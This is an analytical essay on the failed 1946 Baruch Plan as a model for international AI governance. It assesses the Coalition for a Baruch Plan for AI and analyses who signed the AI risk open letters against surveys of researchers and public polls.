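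Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. One was that the plan began with a survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, while the Americans went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game. The Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and had to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Inspections would also have revealed targets for an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine inspections that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

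Neither government wanted an agreement very much. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. By mid-1946 the Americans too were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

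Many American officials also expected their country to stay ahead in atomic weapons for a long time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. It tested one in August 1949, less than four years after he began giving that figure. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up within four years.

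Baruch spent much of his effort trying to end the veto. Critics thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond outside the UN, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules were. But Baruch had publicly insisted on ending it so often that he could no longer compromise. According to Summerscales, Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

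Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances could have, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, or two powers of roughly equal strength that could make equal concessions. The second condition is closer to being met in AI, since Scher and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies are only months behind American ones.

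Most of the other differences make AI harder to control. Private companies develop it, and it is already worth a lot of money. Its dangers are harder to picture than those of atomic bombs, which had just destroyed two cities. A country that can survive a first strike and retaliate gains little from more warheads, but nobody can see a point at which better AI would stop being useful. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against reading too much into one case, because a single shock might have changed the outcome.

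They do find some encouragement in how far the idea got. A proposal that would normally have seemed naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, partly because hard-headed officials supported it for their own reasons. They also make the odder suggestion of looking for allies among officials who are about to leave office, as Henry Stimson was when he urged Truman's cabinet to approach the Soviet Union in September 1945. Guterres made his request five weeks before the end of his own term.

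### Who has proposed it for AI

The usual list of supporters of a Baruch Plan for AI comes from the *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* of the Trustless Computing Association, a small Geneva non-profit. The association leads the campaign for the plan, so it has a reason to count doubtful cases as support.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom discussed the Baruch Plan as history, not as the positive future scenario the campaign describes. His own proposal was a principle for developers that needed no institution. The campaign also says that Ian Hogarth, the investor who later chaired Britain's AI taskforce, called for the plan as a solution in 2018, but by 2023 he was citing CERN. It credits Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, with suggesting a Baruch Plan for AI, based on a May 2023 report in The Economist rather than anything Clark published himself.

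The other two were more cautious, even by the campaign's account. Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute mentioned the plan in a December 2023 interview as a potential solution. The campaign quotes Yoshua Bengio from July 2024 as seeing "an important avenue to explore", which does not necessarily mean he wanted governments to adopt the plan.

By the campaign's own wording, then, two of the five recommended the plan, two thought it worth considering and one had described it. Even this may overstate their support. The campaign also claims that Zaidi and Dafoe endorsed the plan as an inspiration for AI, but most of their lessons are warnings, and they list many ways in which the comparison fails.

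### A constitutional convention for AI

Six non-profit organisations announced the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in September 2024. Its convenor is Rufo Guerreschi, founder of the Trustless Computing Association. The coalition wants a powerful global organisation for AI, much as Baruch wanted one for atomic energy, but it takes its method from the convention that drafted the United States constitution in 1787.

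Governments would send delegates to an assembly to draft a treaty within a fixed time, and none would have a veto. At first, votes would depend on population and economic output. The new organisation would include a laboratory, costing at least $15 billion, that would build advanced AI for its members. An earlier version of the plan, in Guerreschi's *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (2023), also included an agency to enforce a worldwide ban on hazardous AI and another to certify secure computer systems.

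The campaign traces the idea partly to Sam Altman. It says that in March 2023 he called for a global assembly like the convention of 1787, which he described as the "platonic ideal". Altman made the remark in a podcast interview, while discussing who should set the limits on what AI systems do for their users. He imagined people everywhere debating those limits, and did not propose a treaty or offer to convene anyone. His company proposed an international agency two months later, without mentioning a convention.

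The ratification of the US Constitution is a better precedent than it may sound. Under the Articles of Confederation, any one of the thirteen states could block an amendment. The delegates avoided this veto by having their constitution take effect once nine states had ratified it, but only among the states that had done so. Rhode Island, which had boycotted the convention, did not join until 1790, partly because the other states were threatening its trade.

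But the American states had just fought a war on the same side, and they shared a language and most of their law. Virginia, the most populous, had helped start the process, so the main holdout was the smallest state. The delegates also met in secret, which let them change their minds, whereas Guerreschi wants a much more open and participatory assembly. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) cites Switzerland as a second model. The Swiss wrote their constitution in 1848, a few months after a majority of the cantons defeated the others in a civil war.

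The campaign also misreads why the Baruch Plan failed in 1946. The Soviet Union refused the plan partly because Baruch insisted on abolishing the veto, yet the campaign blames vetoes for the failure and promises to avoid them. A large country that expects to be outvoted in an assembly can refuse to join.

Guerreschi tries to prevent this by offering powerful countries more influence over the drafting and a larger share of the benefits. The campaign's summary does not include an exact formula for the votes. If population and economic output counted equally, the United States and China together would have about a third of the votes, and Barbados about one in 20,000. That might do little to address Mia Mottley's complaint at Bridgetown that small states have no say in the rules.

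### If the United States and China stay out

The campaign accepts that its safety aims depend on both countries. It argues that other countries will have good reasons to start without them, because the shared laboratory would give members advanced AI, independence from foreign suppliers and a stronger position in negotiations. In 2023 Guerreschi added that neither could take part unless both accepted. This would stop one of them from dominating the assembly, but either could keep the other out by refusing to join.

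He also pointed to the International Criminal Court, which campaigners and mostly smaller states helped to bring about in the 1990s. The court has convicted people of war crimes, which shows that such a coalition can create a real institution. But the United States, China and Russia never joined, and the court has had little success in restraining them. This gap would matter much more for AI, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and a ban that did not apply to them would miss most of the systems it was meant to cover.

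At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the laboratory's $15 billion would buy roughly 480,000 H100 chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. That is enough chips to train a frontier model, but the largest companies spend more than $15 billion every year. The US government could also refuse to export the chips. The campaign hopes for an independent supply chain eventually, but that would take many years. Until the superpowers accepted limits, a laboratory trying to keep up with them would also add another competitor to the race.

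The members of an assembly without the United States and China could still share models and testers, and agree on conditions for selling AI in their markets, such as the compensation and emergency switch that Mottley wants. They would have more bargaining power together, since a company could hardly ignore a bloc that included India, Brazil and the European Union. But this would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system in California or Beijing.

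By its own account in autumn 2024, the campaign was far from even this, with two full-time volunteers and $1.5 million still to raise. It hoped to have three to seven states by December 2024 and at least 15 by November 2025. It reported meetings with several interested governments but did not name any that had joined.

### Two meanings of "democratic"

Guerreschi and the heads of AI companies both say they want AI under democratic control, but they mean nearly opposite things. Guerreschi's coalition means that all the world's peoples should share in the decisions, whatever kind of government they have. Altman and Dario Amodei, when they turned to supporting an American-led coalition in 2024, meant that democratic states should stay ahead of other states.

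The Trustless Computing Association gives three reasons against leadership by democracies. Preventing the spread of dangerous AI requires nearly every country to comply, and countries left out would have little reason to do so. If the democracies succeeded, a few states and companies would hold immense power. The Association also claims that many states the West calls undemocratic are legitimate and often about as democratic as Western ones.

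The first two are strong. A Kenyan has no vote in American elections, so American leadership gives her no more control over AI than Chinese leadership would. The third is much weaker, and the plan is hard to defend without it. Governments would choose most of the delegates, so the assembly could represent every country without representing all of their peoples. China's delegates would answer to the Communist Party, and weighting votes by population would give the party extra power on behalf of people who cannot vote it out.

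In a 2023 article for the Journal of Democracy, Bengio proposed a middle way between the two, a network of secure, non-profit laboratories under multilateral oversight. They would study how to keep advanced AI under control and prepare defences in case someone else lost control of it. He wanted several laboratories because a single one could fail, or fall into the wrong hands, with nobody able to correct it. Lilienthal's consultants had proposed spreading their plants across countries for a similar reason. However, having several laboratories gives thieves more places to steal from, and multilateral oversight is still oversight by governments, with the public involved only through them.

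Citizens' assemblies involve the public more directly. Organisers choose people by lottery, so that they roughly resemble the population, and give them time to hear experts and discuss a question. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. A Global Assembly of 100 people from around the world discussed climate change in 2021. OpenAI paid for ten experiments in 2023 on how the public could help decide the rules for AI systems.

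Such groups are well suited to questions of value, such as whether AI should ever be allowed to impersonate people, but less useful for deciding how inspectors should check a data centre. The larger difficulty is getting anyone to act on their advice. The Irish parliament took up the citizens' recommendation and called a referendum, but the Global Assembly had no parliament to report to. A company can also pay for a public consultation and then ignore it.

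### What researchers use the nuclear comparison for

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues against using nuclear governance as a model for AI. Nuclear energy depends on well-defined techniques and particular materials. Atomic bombs are also expensive to build and hard to hide, while AI weapons may be cheaper to build and easier to hide.

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, thinks this kind of objection misses much of the comparison's purpose. Her paper *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorts them by subject: the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Those who write about safety regulation are the most optimistic, because they can borrow ordinary tools such as incident reports, liability rules and the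 requirement that an operator show a plant is safe.

She accepts the main objections, most of which critics also raised against an IAEA for AI, and the further point that AI has uses throughout the economy. But she argues that the comparison can help even where the two technologies differ, and she gives three ways it does.

Writers on AI governance draw both concepts and warnings from nuclear history. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, for example, adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back from building superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's attempt. Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan's failure that a plan which locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals. The history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since governments once debated even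 bolder ones.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but a weaker defence of the proposals drawn from it. Hatz left out works that discuss the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, so her sample leans towards people who had already found the comparison worth using. Her test is also hard to fail, because she counts a policy as a lesson whether or not it would work for AI. History can make bad ideas respectable as easily as good ones. When only the United States had the bomb, even Bertrand Russell, who later launched the scientists' appeal for peace, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war.

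The Baruch Plan is most useful for its warnings, though campaigners draw different ones from its failure. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* contrasts the plan's failure with the arms limits that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1970s, which show that bitter rivals can cooperate when neither has to hand over its weapons.

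Boudreaux and his colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. Hatz cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. If both claims are right, the United States and China may be most willing to agree on AI at about the time their race is most dangerous.

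## Who signed, and whether they spoke for the field

Yoshua Bengio was one of the few people who signed nearly every major call between 2015 and 2024, from the request for research to the proposal for a treaty. Most well-known signatories supported only some kinds of call, and thousands of AI researchers signed none of them.

### Eleven people and seven texts

The table shows confirmed signatures, and a dash means only that none is confirmed. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) were invitation-only, so people missing from the last column may not have had the chance to sign.

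| | Research letter, 2015 | Weapons letter, 2015 | Asilomar principles, 2017 | Pause letter, 2023 | Extinction statement, 2023 | Treaty letter, 2023 | IDAIS, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Yi Zeng | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
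| Andrew Yao | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Gary Marcus | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Elon Musk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Demis Hassabis | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Dario Amodei | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Sam Altman | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Yann LeCun | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, which commits its signatories to nothing, but did not sign the pause letter or the treaty letter. Hassabis, DeepMind's head, had called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2015, but DeepMind did not sell any, so a ban would have had little effect on its business. Some employees went further than their bosses and signed the pause letter. When it had 1,125 names, The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers and a Google developer among them, but nobody from OpenAI.

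LeCun signed texts on research, weapons and general principles, but stopped signing when later ones called for limits on frontier models. He may not have changed his mind, since the 2015 research letter was deliberately broad. Hinton signed both 2015 letters and went on to join the 2023 warnings, but only after leaving Google. Yao joined later still, with the first IDAIS statement.

Nine of the eleven work in North America or Britain, and the other two in China. All are men, which partly reflects the field, since women made up about one in ten of the researchers in a large 2023 survey population. The longer lists are more varied, but computer scientists and executives still dominate them. Few signatories have negotiated or inspected arms agreements, although many of the proposals depend on such work. Geoffrey Odlum, the former diplomat who signed the treaty letter, was an exception.

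### The organisers and their money

The Future of Life Institute organised four of these seven texts. Its best-known donor is Musk, but Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, gave it far more in 2021, when he donated cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which published the extinction statement, received about $5 million in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

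This money leaves the organisers less dependent on AI companies than many university laboratories are. It also comes from a few very rich people who take catastrophic risks from AI seriously, which helps explain why so many of the letters are about those risks.

The wording of the extinction statement committed signatories to far less than the wording of the treaty letter did, so the number of signatures on each is weak evidence of which idea had more support.

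The organiser also decides whom to ask first. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before it published the pause letter. Later signatories saw a list that already included Bengio and Russell, and some may have signed largely because they trusted those two. How the organiser groups signatories can matter too. The Center for AI Safety sorts them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and puts Hassabis and Amodei among the scientists. This is fair, given their research, but it means that a count of the scientists includes the heads of two AI companies.

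Signature totals are a better measure of publicity than of agreement. The pause letter came out soon after GPT-4 and drew about twelve times as many signatures as the February 2024 letter from the Elders and the Future of Life Institute, which had 2,672. Yet the later letter asked for much less on AI and was presumably easier to agree with.

### Why experts signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter to find out what they had meant by signing it. These were mostly the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and others connected with MIT. The students received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

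Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One signatory had not read the whole text.

The signatories wanted somebody to slow down, or at least to notice their concerns. Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves and was counting on regulators. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". He believed companies had slowed down because of it, but admitted nobody could know how fast they would otherwise have gone.

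Their views on regulation were just as varied, though none of them fully trusted the free market with AI. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want OpenAI to stop its work. James Koppel thought nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1 per cent chance of eradicating humanity was too high. Vardi and two others mentioned regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, which was the closest any of them came to demanding international control.

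The study was a course paper without peer review. Only about a quarter of the people approached replied, and it excluded by design everyone who had refused to sign. But even a small sample can show that people with incompatible aims signed the same letter. The letter did demand a pause, as the politicians who cited it said, but many of the people who signed it were not demanding one themselves.

### What a signature can prove

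A signature shows that a particular person was willing to stand behind a text in public, which can be useful evidence. AI Impacts, a Californian research group, notes in the *FAQ* on its surveys of researchers that people have often assumed or claimed that nobody working in AI worries about extinction. The CAIS statement alone disproves that. According to its organisers' press release, the signatories included people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning.

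A list of signatories does not show how many of their colleagues agree. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at six leading conferences and journals. Even if all of the roughly 350 original signatories of the extinction statement had belonged to that group, they would have made up less than 2 per cent of it. CAIS presumably never asked most of the others to sign, so their absence does not mean they rejected the statement.

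A signature also does not show that the view is correct. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. As DW pointed out, Bengio and Hinton signed the extinction statement but LeCun did not, so a reader who defers to eminent scientists still has to choose between them.

Volunteers may also differ greatly from other people. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad was 50.5 per cent. Researchers in the 2023 survey had given an average of 16.2 per cent and a median of 5 per cent. Slightly different wording and more than two years of progress in AI explain some of the gap, but probably not most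 of it. Signatories are also volunteers, so surveys are a better guide to the field.

### What surveys of researchers found

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for 2023. The latest survey dates from December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report, summarises them.

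| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Results most relevant to the calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 machine learning researchers | 17% | High trust in international and scientific organisations to guide AI in the public interest |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | 15% | Median 5% chance of extinction or similar; about 35% wanted slower progress, 27% the current pace and 35% faster |
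| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors from the same six | 10% | Median 10% chance; 34% slower, 29% the current pace, 34% faster |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | More than 4,000 AI researchers | 4% | 3% named existential risk as their main concern |

The signatories of the extinction statement were not far from their colleagues in their view of the danger itself. In the 2024 survey round, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance of human extinction, or of an equally severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10 per cent or more. Someone who believes that could easily agree that reducing the risk should be a priority.

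The pause letter had much less support. AI Impacts asked researchers which worldwide pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and they split almost evenly. The Decoder reported that in 2023 three times as many researchers chose "much faster" as chose "much slower", the option nearest to a pause. Support for "much slower" rose from 5 per cent to 9 per cent by the end of 2024. The mildest call had the most support, with 72 per cent wanting more AI safety research, as signatories had asked in January 2015.

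None of these questions mentioned a treaty or an inspectorate. The 2019 survey came closest to asking about international governance, but trusting the United Nations more than Facebook does not imply wanting it to license models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in 2025. Twenty of them thought automating AI research was among the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about how to govern it. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive progress. The one-sentence format that Krueger had suggested for the extinction statement avoided this kind of disagreement.

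### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Most of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply, so critics suspect that those who fear AI were more willing to take part. AI Impacts answers that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that it paid people to respond, and that about 95 per cent of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. It also found that the median estimate among people who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines was also 5 per cent.

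This last check is fairly convincing, because people who have hardly considered the subject are unlikely to have taken part because of it. But it does not show that people who did not respond would have given the same answers. They may be at least as worried as those who did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

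The wording of a question can also shift forecasts by decades. In the 2024 round, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they put the even chance at 2098. Estimates of extinction risk deserve at least as much caution, since there are no past cases to calculate from.

The low figure in the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues does not necessarily conflict with the others, because the survey asked an open question about people's main concern. A researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster may still worry more about something that is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46 per cent for a very powerful AI with the wrong goals.

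Staff of frontier companies are probably under-represented, because AI Impacts takes its names from conferences where their employers now publish less. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, has released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several spoke openly about extinction, and one put the chance at about half. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

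Opinion may have moved since 2024. In October 2026, soon after OpenAI paused some of its training, the website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40 per cent wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop that development. With so few respondents, each figure could be wrong by about ten percentage points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random.

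### The public and the "global watchdog"

Campaigners for a treaty often appeal to public opinion. Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, Miotti and Wasil cited YouGov polls in which 78 per cent supported a "global watchdog" to regulate powerful AI and 82 per cent preferred slowing its development. They presented these figures as the views of the British and American public. They credited the polling to two organisations, one of which was Control AI, where both worked. The figures may be accurate, but campaigners choose which poll questions to commission and which results to publish.

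"Watchdog" is a friendly word for a regulator. It suggests protection, but not what the body would cost, which governments would run it or whom it could punish. People might answer differently if they were asked about an international agency that could shut down a company in their own country, or told that their country would have to give up a lead over China.

In September 2026, the firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico, just after current and former Anthropic staff had warned that AI could kill everyone. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development, 31 per cent wanted it to continue and 22 per cent did not know. Support was lower than in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, which had found a clear majority for holding back superintelligence. The two results are compatible, because a pause would affect AI that people already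 use, while a condition on superintelligence would not.

The public seems more worried than the experts. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of AI experts but only 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The signatories' views on slowing AI down may therefore have been closer to the public's than to their own profession's. But most of the treaty proposals would depend on foreign inspectors visiting a country's data centres, and none of these polls included a question about whether people would accept that.
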